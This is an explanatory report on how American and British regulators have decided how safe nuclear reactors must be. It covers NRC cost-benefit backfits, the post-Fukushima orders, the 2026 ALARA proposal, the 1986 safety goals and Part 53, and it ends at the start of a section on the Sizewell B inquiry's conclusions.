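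On these figures the NRC could order the change if it cost $900,000 but not if it cost $2 million. A full analysis would also count the property, cleanup and replacement electricity that an averted accident saves, which raises the highest cost the NRC could justify, and would discount future benefits, which reduces it. At 7 percent a year, a rate the NRC used for its 2026 radiation proposal, 20 years of benefits at $52,000 a year are worth only about $550,000 today.

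Whether a backfit is justified depends as much on the price assigned to a person-rem as on the engineering. The NRC used $1,000 per person-rem until 1995 and then $2,000 for roughly two decades. At $2,000, the change in the example is worth $400,000, so a $900,000 backfit that the staff could not have justified in 2010 would pass now at the same plant with the same risk. No legislature voted on any of these prices. The value of preventing a death comes largely from studies of how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. This is another use of revealed preference, and it has many of the weaknesses that critics found in Starr's version.

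The multiplication also treats a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a million person-rem the same as a certain 10 person-rem every year. It applies no extra strictness to large accidents, as Farmer's line does. It also doesn't favor safety when cost and benefit are close, whereas Britain's test requires a measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

### The orders after Fukushima

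In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. A year later the NRC issued three orders to American plants. The most important required every operator to prepare for a disaster worse than the plant's designers had assumed. Operators had to be able to keep the reactor core, the containment and the pool of spent fuel cool without normal power, at first with the plant's own equipment, then with portable pumps and generators stored nearby, and finally with supplies from off site.

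The NRC's commissioners declared this equipment necessary for adequate protection, so they did not weigh its cost. They did the same for an order requiring reliable vents on reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. They exempted the remaining order, which required gauges to measure the water level in spent fuel pools, from the backfit rule altogether.

Late in 2012 the NRC's staff proposed adding filters to the vents. Operators may have to release gas from a containment to keep it from bursting, and a filter traps much of the radioactive material in that gas. Several European countries had already installed such filters. The staff did not consider filters necessary for adequate protection, so they had to pass the cost test, and the benefits the staff could put in dollars were less than the price, roughly $15 million per reactor. The staff recommended them anyway because the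 calculation left out some considerations, including uncertainty about how an accident would unfold and the value of an extra barrier.

A rough calculation shows why filters do badly on this test. If an accident requiring the filter happens once in 50,000 reactor-years and the plant has 20 years left, the chance of ever using the filter is 1 in 2,500. A $15 million filter would then have to avert $37.5 billion of harm in that one accident to justify its cost.

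In March 2013 the Commission turned the proposal down, but it required stronger vents that would work during a core-damage accident and asked for more study of ways to filter releases. In 2015 it stopped work on a filtering rule.

The pumps and the filters were both responses to the same accident. Treating them differently can be defended on the grounds that pumps can keep the fuel from melting, whereas a filter only limits what escapes afterwards. But the Act concerns protection of the public, and the release is what matters to a family living downwind. The Commission published no accident frequency to show why adequate protection required the pumps but not the filters. If the pumps had needed to pass the cost test, they could well have failed, since nobody had a good estimate of how often such extreme disasters happen. An advantage of the Act leaving the standard undefined is that the NRC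 could act within a year without that estimate.

In 2019 the commissioners disagreed about what "adequate protection", a phrase from 1954, required. A draft of the rule that would make the 2012 order permanent required operators to protect the portable equipment against the floods and earthquakes that newer studies showed were possible at each site. The Commission removed this requirement by three votes to two. The majority thought the backfit rule did not justify a general requirement and left the newer hazards to plant-by-plant review. The two dissenters thought that protection against these hazards was part of adequate protection and should be required whatever the cost.

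### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

In July 2026, in response to Executive Order 14300, the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA for radiation doses and keep only the dose limits. The rule would apply to hospitals and laboratories as well as power plants.

The annual radiation dose limits are 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the agency chose the workers' limit in 1991 so that the risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation.

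ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that every dose carries some risk. In the order, the president said that the model and ALARA lacked a "sound scientific basis" (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*) and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC considered them but found that the science does not support a safe threshold. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the annual limit for workers. It kept the linear model because it knew of no better one that was ready for use. Kriha and colleagues think keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court, since the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

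The NRC's case against ALARA is about how people apply it. The agency says "reasonable" has gradually come to mean that licensees should use any available way to reduce a dose, however small the gain. Licensees generally spend well above the NRC's own price per person-rem, and how much they will spend varies widely. Because the duty is vague, inspectors can also enforce it unevenly. In 2021 the NRC answered similar complaints by explaining that ALARA requires only reasonable measures. It still considers that description correct but now believes that another clarification would not change behavior. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "We're raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety," in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026).

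In place of ALARA, the NRC would require stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. A worker expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and above 0.5 rem the employer would have to monitor that worker's dose. Both requirements already exist. A licensee could use the price of $5,200 per person-rem to show that any further measure is not worthwhile. For example, shielding that spared ten workers 0.1 rem each would avert one person-rem, so the licensee could decline to install it if it cost $6,000.

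The limits are also more flexible than the chairman's statement suggests. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25. Licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case. Operators must currently consider corrective action when exposure from a plant's routine emissions reaches 10 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem). The NRC would raise that threshold to 25. Nuclear News reports that, by the NRC's estimate, this raises the added risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people. The NRC expects actual doses to be much lower, because the estimate assumes someone living at the plant's boundary.

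The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) objects to the NRC keeping the model in which every dose carries some risk while dropping the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Under that model, allowing avoidable doses allows avoidable cancers. UCS's nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, said in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the agency was doing this just to save the industry money. He also told McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, that ALARA already allows tradeoffs against cost and that the NRC should improve it. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the ADVANCE Act, opposed weakening the standard before the proposal came out, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation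 standard*.

Radiation specialists are more divided. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University told Nuclear News that he approves of the core idea of ALARA but that people have consistently misinterpreted it. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favors the graded approach, but she would monitor individual workers from 0.1 rem. She also doubts that the NRC can sensibly extend annual limits without tracking lifetime exposure.

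The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates them at $9.53 million a year for the industry and about $950,000 for federal and state regulators. If each person-rem is valued at $5,200, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year across all American licensees would cancel out the savings. Bahadori pointed out that workers might also demand higher pay if their doses rose. The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay far below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

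The NRC's legal position under the 1987 and 1989 rulings is that the limits alone provide adequate protection. ALARA is therefore an improvement beyond adequate protection, and the agency may weigh that improvement against its cost. The NRC's reasons for keeping the workers' limit at 5 rem complicate this position. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, advises an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC declined to match this partly because American workers, with ALARA in force, already received less than 2 rem. Kathryn Higley, who heads the council that Congress chartered to advise on radiation, told McDermott that the United States may need to align its limit with the international one if ALARA is dropped.

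The public had 45 days to comment, until August 31. ASNT (2026), a professional society whose members include industrial radiographers, reports that several participants in a public meeting found this too short for such large changes, and that the NRC reportedly refused to extend it. In July the agency expected to finish the rule within months. As of late November 2026 the rule still appears to be a proposal, so ALARA would remain in force for the reactors and hospitals it already covers.

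## The US safety goals of 1986

In August 1986 the NRC published its first numerical goals for limiting the risk a nuclear plant adds for people living nearby. Accidents at a plant should raise the average neighbor's yearly risk of sudden accidental death by no more than 0.1 percent, and the plant's operation should raise the yearly risk of fatal cancer in the surrounding area by no more than 0.1 percent. The commissioners kept these goals separate from adequate protection, the standard every plant must meet, so a reactor that misses the goals can legally keep running.

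### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the first full attempt to calculate the risk of American reactors. His team built event trees for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They thought most meltdowns would kill few people or none. They also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been the focus of the AEC's long hearing on emergency cooling.

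The NRC published the final study in October 1975 with a summary for general readers. The summary said that an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Critics attacked the comparison and the confidence behind it, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. A year later the group reported that the method was a real advance, but said it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It thought Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty and that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

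Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators did not recognize the leak, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the likelier ones. The accident restored some trust in the method, but the estimates of total risk remained as uncertain as before.

Rasmussen's team had calculated a risk, but their study did not directly address what level of risk was acceptable, as the NRC's senior staff official noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001).

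### The demand for a stated philosophy

Officials had suggested numbers before the accident. In 1973 the AEC's regulatory staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and defined "serious" as exceeding the doses in the AEC's siting rules. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency to Congress, but for an accident as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet. An accident could exceed the siting doses and do far less harm than that, so the staff's proposal was much stricter.

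After Three Mile Island, both the Kemeny Commission and the NRC's special inquiry told the agency to explain what it was trying to achieve and how safe it thought reactors had to be. The NRC replied that it was ready to issue "an explicit policy statement on safety philosophy", including how it traded safety against cost. It listed the statement as item V.A.1 of its post-accident action plan.

The advisory committee had already recommended numerical goals in May 1979, seven weeks after the accident. It conceded that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought that numbers would give decision-makers a yardstick. The commissioners invited it to develop the idea, and in October 1980 it sent them the trial scheme of paired limits and goals described earlier. According to NRC, the committee called choosing these numbers mainly a social and political task,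 and offered its own only as a focus for discussion.

Several features of that scheme were later dropped. The committee set its limits for the most exposed individuals, those living closest to the plant, and made them five times stricter for early deaths than for cancers many years later. It also limited the chance of a large release once fuel had melted, because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a melting frequency much below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

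### Rival numbers from the industry

Industry groups and individual engineers also circulated proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested in 1981 that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of death of its most exposed neighbor. For the population as a whole, it suggested fewer than 0.1 deaths a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity, roughly that of one large reactor. It accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor-year, reasoning that the country should not have another accident like Three Mile Island more than once in several decades. Further improvements would have to cost less than $100 per person-rem averted, a tenth of the figure then used in routine radiation protection. The forum also opposed making a risk assessment a condition of any plant's license.

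Chauncey Starr, whose 1969 paper had started the debate over revealed preference, now worked at the utilities' research institute. He proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year for an individual, equal to the risks of routine living, and a design target about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The gap between the two allowed for errors in the estimates. Starr argued that owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, because an accident can destroy an expensive plant without hurting anyone outside it. In his view, the regulator was needed mainly for measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote siting, and to check that owners acted in their own financial interest.

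Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, drew limit lines like Farmer's. For accidents expected once in 10,000 reactor-years, they offered a choice between a limit of 100 eventual cancer deaths, under a "balanced" policy, and a limit of 0.1, under an "emphasized" policy. The engineering was the same under both policies.

### From draft to final statement

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, at Palo Alto in April and at Harpers Ferry in July, for people from industry, public interest groups and universities. At the first, participants discussed what a safety goal should contain, with the advisory committee's scheme as one example. At the second, they reviewed a draft statement. The commissioners published a proposal for comment in February 1982 and held four public meetings that year.

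The 0.1 percent ratio was already in the 1982 proposal, and most of the later changes concerned what stood around it:

| | Cancer objective averaged over | Core-melt objective | Price per person-rem averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 proposal | 50 miles | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | $1,000, for improvements beyond the goals |
| 1983 trial version | 50 miles | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | $1,000, mainly where a plant missed a goal |
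| 1986 final statement | 10 miles | None | None |

The commissioners did much of the editing themselves. NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1983), a memo from that January, gave the five commissioners a marked-up text they had requested two days earlier. Each change had a note citing the transcript page where they had discussed it. They removed from the trial version a promise to keep societal risks as low as reasonably achievable, and barred anyone from litigating the goals in licensing hearings during the two-year trial.

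During the trial, the staff compared the goals with a few decisions the agency had already made and found them broadly consistent. The main technical change that followed was to average cancer risk over people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50. This made the objective stricter, because distant residents who receive little radiation lower the average. A 50-mile circle has 25 times the area of a 10-mile circle, so if people were spread evenly and nearly all the exposure fell within 10 miles, the old objective would have allowed up to 25 times as much risk for people within the smaller circle. Some advisers wanted to reduce the distance further, to one mile.

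In early 1986 the staff also suggested that the policy not state the numerical objectives separately. The advisory committee objected, and the commissioners kept the separate statements.

### The goals and what they permit

The final statement has two qualitative goals:

- Protection of individuals must be such that they "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from a plant's operation.
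- Risks to society must be "comparable to or less than the risks of generating electricity" by competing technologies that are viable, and must also not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two quantitative health objectives serve to judge whether plants achieve these goals:

- For "an average individual in the vicinity" of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the combined risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face. The vicinity extends one mile from the site boundary.
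- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the combined risk of fatal cancer from every other cause. The population is everyone within 10 miles.

A prompt death is one that follows soon after the accident from a very high dose of radiation. To turn the percentages into yearly risks, the NRC multiplied them by ordinary American death rates:

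| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 percent | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Equivalent to | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

Together the goals allow someone living next to the plant a risk of death of about 2.5 in a million a year. This is a quarter of the limit the Atomic Industrial Forum had wanted, but the forum would have applied its limit to the most exposed person, while the NRC uses an average.

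Calculating these risks for a real plant is laborious. Analysts must estimate how often the core is damaged and how much radioactive material escapes, then model the weather, the spread of the plume, the evacuation and the doses people receive. For everyday decisions, the NRC therefore came to use two frequencies as proxies. The core damage frequency has a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The large early release frequency, which covers accidents that release a great deal of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, has a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

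Suppose a plant exactly meets both benchmarks. If a large early release gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death, that person's yearly risk is 1/100,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 2 million, which equals the health objective. The early-release benchmark is therefore strict enough as long as the chance of death is below 1 in 20. For cancer, the yearly risk is 1/10,000 multiplied by the average person's chance of a fatal cancer after core damage, so the plant meets the objective of 1 in 500,000 as long as that chance is below 1 in 50.

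At the core-damage benchmark, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an average of one accident a century (100 reactors × 100 years × 1/10,000 per reactor per year). The chance of at least one accident in that time is about 63 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. If the United States reached the president's target of 400 gigawatts with reactors of today's average size, the average would be about four accidents a century.

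### What the commissioners dropped and left out

The commissioners dropped the core-melt objective from the final statement, although the advisory committee had urged the NRC to give it more attention. In its place they wrote that they aimed at "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would occur at any American plant. They noted that, beyond any harm to health, such an accident can erode public confidence and destabilize the industry even if the containment holds. But the staff went on to use a benchmark that implies one accident a century, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of none.

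They also dropped the price of $1,000 per person-rem, though the NRC kept using it in cost-benefit analyses. The advisory committee had worried that cost-benefit calculations would become the major factor in safety decisions instead of one consideration among several.

The goals exclude sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its likelihood. This is defensible, since an attacker chooses when and where to strike rather than failing at random like a pump. However, it means a plant can meet the goals without its risk from sabotage, whose size is unknown, being counted. The goals also exclude the risks of making and disposing of nuclear fuel, which the NRC had considered separately and judged small.

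Land contamination has caused more argument. An accident that forces 100,000 people out of their homes for years but kills none of them by radiation would not count against either health objective. A successful evacuation lowers the calculated risk. The advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers in 1980 but could find no sound rationale for a limit. In 1997 the staff pointed to Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded in April 1986, as evidence of how much such losses matter to a society. In 2000 they still advised against a numerical goal because the methods for predicting contamination were too weak.

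The Fukushima accident led the NRC to reconsider how it treats economic losses. In 2012 most members of its advisory committee favored exploring changes, while three preferred only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The commissioners chose to update only the guidance in 2013, and wrote that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health. The law supports that ranking, since the Act refers to health and safety. But this doesn't explain why a nonbinding goal could not mention the most likely large harm from a reactor accident.

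### Who decided, and who wanted more

The commissioners agreed on the safety goals in June 1986, two months after Chernobyl and in the last days of Nunzio Palladino's term as chairman. The decision attracted little notice. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) covered it in three sentences. Palladino's successor, Lando Zech, signed the statement, and the NRC published it in August.

Congress didn't vote on the safety goals. The commissioners had their general powers under the Atomic Energy Act, a recommendation from a presidential commission and several rounds of public comment, but none of these determined what number they should choose. They issued the goals as a policy statement, the legal form with the least force. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers, but it is not a regulation, and a neighbor can't go to court because a plant's risk exceeds the 0.1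 percent goal. The commissioners added that the goals did not replace the regulations and were not enough on their own to justify a licensing decision.

Two commissioners who supported the statement published separate views with it. James Asselstine thought the statement should have balanced preventing accidents against containing them, and he had proposed that containments fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. The NRC's later benchmarks allow a large early release in 1 in 10 such accidents. He also wanted to define a large release as one that would give a person at the site boundary 5 rem, and to decide how to weigh costs. He suspected that his colleagues had chosen the goals with the apparent safety of existing plants in mind.

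Frederick Bernthal wrote that he did not disapprove of what the statement contained but that it left too much unsaid. He would have told the public to expect, across all the country's reactors, severe core damage no more than once in 100 years on average and an accident with substantial damage off site no more than once in 1,000 years.

For the roughly 100 US reactors of 1986, Bernthal's first figure, one accident a century nationwide, equals the 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year that the commissioners had just removed. His version is easier for a voter to understand. It also requires each reactor to be twice as safe if the number of reactors doubles. The NRC's benchmark stays the same for each reactor, so the expected number of accidents would double with the fleet.

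### Are there good reasons for 0.1 percent?

The commissioners chose 0.1 percent mainly because they thought a risk that low would give people living or working near a plant no special concern. They said the figure appropriately reflected both qualitative goals, but that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. If so, the same reasoning would have supported 0.05 or 0.2 percent.

A risk of this size is arguably negligible for an individual. Among 100,000 people living within 10 miles of a plant, about 200 die of cancer each year, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 14. The objective allows the plant to add 0.2. Like Adams and Stone in 1967, the commissioners could point to differences in death rates that are far larger than what the plant would add and that nobody worries about. An increase this small would also be undetectable in health records, so whether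 a plant meets the objective can only be judged by calculation.

The case is much weaker for society, because an average of 0.2 deaths a year could come from rare accidents that each kill many people. If all the deaths resulted from core-damage accidents at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, each accident would kill 2,000 of the 100,000 neighbors, and the plant would still just meet the objective. In 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective, often described as a measure of societal risk, is another measure of individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people live near the plant. With a million neighbors, the same accident would kill 20,000, and the plant would still meet the objective. The committee's 1980 draft gave extra weight to large accidents, which would have addressed part of this problem.

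The ratio also has no clear connection to the goal of comparing nuclear power with its competitors. The 1980 draft based its societal cancer limit on estimates of deaths caused by coal. The final objectives use cancer from all causes, so a plant's result would be the same whether the alternative was a coal plant or a wind farm. Using other accidents as the baseline is also odd because the limit rises when those accidents kill more people. The US accidental death rate has risen since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, and exceeded 6 in 10,000 a year in the early 2020s. Applied literally, the 0.1 percent rule would now permit more deaths from reactors. The NRC has avoided this by continuing to use the old figure of 5 in 10 million.

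The goals also raise a question of consent. The commissioners wrote that they were discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths", and compared the risk with those of driving, swimming, flying and generating electricity from coal. People choose to drive and swim, mostly for their own benefit, but a resident who was there before the plant did not choose its risk in the same way. Surveys by Fischhoff and his colleagues had already shown that this difference matters to people, yet nobody asked a sample of plant neighbors whether the 0.1 percent goal would leave them without special concern.

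Asselstine's suspicion also has some support. In 1990 the commissioners reported that the plants with completed risk assessments did better than the health objectives required. That could mean the plants were very safe, the goals were undemanding or the assessments were optimistic.

### How the NRC has used the goals

In June 1990 the commissioners told their staff that the goals define "how safe is safe enough" and should guide how far to go when proposing improvements. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, recommended adding this guidance to the statement itself. The goals thus became a limit on how much more safety to ask for, as well as a target. The commissioners told the staff to use the goals to judge regulations, not individual plants, and declined to link them to adequate protection. They also restored the core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000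 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

Designers of new reactors were by then aiming for 1 in 100,000. The commissioners applauded this but refused to require it.

The final 1986 statement also asked the staff to examine a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". The staff spent several years on a definition based on the smallest release that could cause one prompt death. Suppose 500 people live within a mile and such a release kills one of them. Their average yearly risk is then 1/1,000,000 × 1/500, or 1 in 500 million, which is 250 times lower than the health objective allows. The staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline stricter than the objectives by several orders of magnitude, and the commissioners ended the work in 1993.

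In practice, the goals have mainly affected two kinds of decision. When the staff consider a backfit, they use the core damage frequency to screen for a substantial increase in protection. A cut of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly qualifies, but if a plant's total frequency is already lower than that, no backfit can achieve such a cut and the staff have to rely on other arguments. Since the late 1990s, operators have also used the two stand-in frequencies to ask for changes to their own requirements. If a plant is above the early-release benchmark, its operator should propose only changes that reduce that risk or leave it the same, but below the benchmark some changes may increase risk slightly.

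This second use shaped the attempt to revise the statement in 2000. At a thinly attended workshop the previous November, a representative of the campaign group Public Citizen feared that new goals would be used to relax regulation, and doubted the risk assessments behind them. Industry representatives feared that making the core damage frequency a full goal would create a much stricter standard than the health objectives. Neither side pressed for a revision.

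The staff proposed making the prevention of core damage a qualitative goal and keeping 1 in 10,000 as a supporting number. NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) records that the commissioners rejected the new goal by three votes to two. Nils Diaz, in the majority, thought it would add confusion for little benefit. The chairman, Richard Meserve, voted for it but opposed making the number a goal too. He warned that subtle changes in assumptions can alter the results of a risk assessment, so treating the number as a limit would tempt people to "tweak" their models until they met it.

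A majority of the advisory committee wanted to go further and set upper limits on risk, about 1 in 1,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 10,000 per year for a large early release. The NRC would act immediately if a plant exceeded the limits, weigh costs against benefits if its risk fell between the limits and the goals, and leave it alone if its risk was below the goals. The commissioners thought they had too little experience with risk-based regulation to adopt this. Limits would have given the public a stated risk at which the regulator must step in, which the goals don't. But the proposed core-damage limit was very lenient, since 100 reactors exactly at the limit would have a core-damage accident every ten years on average.

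Travers submitted the revised text in January 2001, which included the statement that the goals "are not limits, but goals." He did not seek further public comment because the workshop had already covered the changes. The commissioners declined to issue the revision, and the 1986 statement remains unchanged.

### Advanced reactors and Part 53

Core damage frequency makes little sense for some reactors now under development, such as molten-salt designs whose fuel is liquid in normal operation. The risk to people living nearby can be compared across all designs, so the health objectives have become more important for new reactors than they were for old ones.

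In 2019 Congress told the NRC to create a licensing framework that uses risk information and works for any technology, but again did not set an acceptable level of risk. The following year the commissioners gave their safety goals a stronger role than the 1986 statement had, describing the goals and related expectations as "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors".

The NRC then endorsed an industry method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The applicant groups accidents into families and plots each family on a graph of frequency against the dose at the site boundary over 30 days. The graph has a target line, which includes a point at 750 rem, a dose that would very probably kill, and a frequency of 5 in 10 million per plant-year. The NRC cautions that the line is not a limit. The applicant also adds up the risk from all the families. The total must not exceed 5 in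 10 million a year for prompt death or 2 in a million a year for cancer. This avoids the weakness in Farmer's line, where many accidents could each pass separately. The allowance covers the whole plant, so several small reactors on one site have to share it.

Part 53 is the optional licensing rule that the NRC wrote in response to the 2019 law and made final in March 2026. The staff's 2023 draft included the health objectives in the regulation, which would have made the 1986 goals legal requirements. The commissioners had them removed before publishing the proposed rule in October 2024. Under that proposal, each applicant would instead choose a comprehensive measure of the plant's risk and a performance objective, and ask the NRC to accept both.

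If the final text kept this structure, the 1986 numbers apply to a Part 53 reactor through guidance and the NRC's judgment of each application. This approach suits very different designs and addresses Meserve's worry about calculating to satisfy a legal limit. It also means that each applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk for its own plant. A number in the regulation would have applied to every applicant, and objectors could have held both the company and the NRC to it.

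## The Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C inquiries

At the public inquiry into Sizewell B, from 1983 to 1985, objectors cross-examined the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) and the officials who would license the reactor about whether it was safe enough. During the same period, the NRC did not let anyone litigate its trial safety goals in a licensing hearing. The CEGB, the state-owned generating company for England and Wales, planned to build Sizewell B on the Suffolk coast. A second inquiry, in 1988 and 1989, considered a station of the same type at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

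### How an inquiry worked

A public inquiry was one stage in a planning decision made by a minister. An inspector, usually a senior planning barrister in a case this large, heard witnesses for the developer and the objectors, and each side could cross-examine the other's witnesses. The inspector then sent the minister a report and a recommendation, which the minister could reject.

The CEGB applied for the minister's consent in January 1981 under the Electric Lighting Act of 1909, according to *Sizewell B public inquiry* (1987), a summary by the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield. The Act contained no test for the risk of a reactor accident. The CEGB also needed a license from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the branch of HSE that regulated reactors. The inquiry formally concerned only the minister's consent, but Layfield heard evidence on safety as well as on need, cost and the landscape.

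The Sizewell B inquiry sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. Peter Walker, the energy secretary who had to make the decision, called it the longest and most exhaustive planning inquiry in British history (Hansard, 1987). The economist John Kay, in *Meeting of closed minds*, counts 195 witnesses and more than 4,000 letters of objection.

Layfield also investigated for himself, with the help of four expert assessors and consultants he hired to examine the economic case. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988), in *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry*, treat these methods as an extension of the usual adversarial procedure, while *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry* likens the result to a commission of investigation. An inspector who only adjudicates must rely on the evidence the parties choose to bring, and at Sizewell one party could bring far more than the others.

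### Who could afford to object

Friends of the Earth, the Council for the Protection of Rural England and the Town and Country Planning Association led the opposition, alongside local residents. At a preliminary meeting in June 1982, counsel for Friends of the Earth asked for public money so that objectors could test the CEGB's case properly. Layfield sent the arguments to the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, and asked him to consider them, according to Hansard (1982). A committee of Suffolk County Council had also supported funding. Lawson refused and told the Commons that the electricity unions strongly opposed paying objectors (Hansard, *Pressurised water reactor Sizewell*).

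Nobody seems to have kept a full account of what each side spent. In Hansard (2002) a minister put the cost of running the inquiry at about £2.5 million and the full cost, including the parties' own spending, at several times that. The imbalance is still clear, because the CEGB presented a computer model of the whole electricity system and could ultimately charge its costs to electricity customers, including the objectors.

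A CEGB witness distinguished "open expertise" from "closed expertise", meaning matters on which only the CEGB was competent to speak. Kay finds this attitude patronizing, but he also criticizes the campaign groups. He thinks they contributed nothing useful on the business case and felt threatened by Layfield's consultants. The government was partly responsible for the groups' weakness, since it had refused them money to hire analysts.

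### The contests over reactor risk

The CEGB's own design target was that all accidents causing an uncontrolled release of radioactive material should together happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Objectors disputed both the target and the claim that the design met it.

Sizewell B would be Britain's first pressurized water reactor, whose core sits in a steel vessel full of water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the vessel burst, emergency cooling water would drain away and no safety system could save the core. The CEGB therefore had to show that the vessel would practically never burst.

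Operating experience could not show that a vessel's yearly chance of bursting was below 1 in 10 million. After 3,000 vessel-years without a burst, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance was below about 1 in 1,000. Showing the lower figure would take 30 million vessel-years without a burst.

The argument was therefore about cracks. Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist and former chief scientific adviser to the government, had warned in the 1970s that a crack might grow unnoticed until the vessel failed. A study group under the physicist Walter Marshall examined how to prevent this. Marshall became chairman of the CEGB in 1982. In May of that year, an MP asked how much the group's findings would add to the cost of the vessel, and a minister left the question to the inquiry, according to Hansard (1982).

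According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors, the CEGB answered first by building the vessel to an established code, with extra precautions on materials and quality. The CEGB then showed that the vessel could tolerate defects and that its own inspection methods could find them. ONR still uses this reasoning. For new designs, it aims for the vessel to survive a crack at least twice the size of the smallest one inspectors can reliably find, after allowing for growth and for the steel becoming more brittle. If inspectors can reliably find a 10-millimeter crack and it could grow by 2 millimeters, the vessel would have to tolerate one of 24 millimeters.

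Layfield concluded that the risk of the vessel exploding was extremely remote, and the Hinkley inspector later agreed. In 1991 the MP Ken Livingstone asked for any studies of the damage such an explosion would do to property and land. A minister replied in Hansard (1991) that nobody had made any, because the inspectors had judged an explosion so remote. This reverses the logic of Farmer's line, which requires knowing the size of an accident before deciding how rare it must be.

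Layfield was less reassured about operators. He found that human error could greatly affect safety and that no reliable methods yet existed for quantifying it. Stanley Orme, Labour's energy spokesman, thought such methods should exist before anyone approved the station.

Objectors also had to question a design that the regulator had not finished assessing. A Commons committee had recommended that the inspectorate grant its license before the inquiry, and the government had agreed. But in February 1987, almost two years after the hearings closed, Orme complained that there was still no license. The chief inspector, Eddie Ryder, had told the committee that his inspectorate had chosen to delay new projects rather than lower standards. According to Hansard (1987), the inspectorate and the CEGB were still finishing the station's safety report at the end of April, seven weeks after the minister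 had approved the station.

*Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, a study of the first year of hearings, concludes that the policy on safety review limited scrutiny of many specific design features and encouraged objectors to raise general issues that were largely insoluble.

### What Layfield concluded

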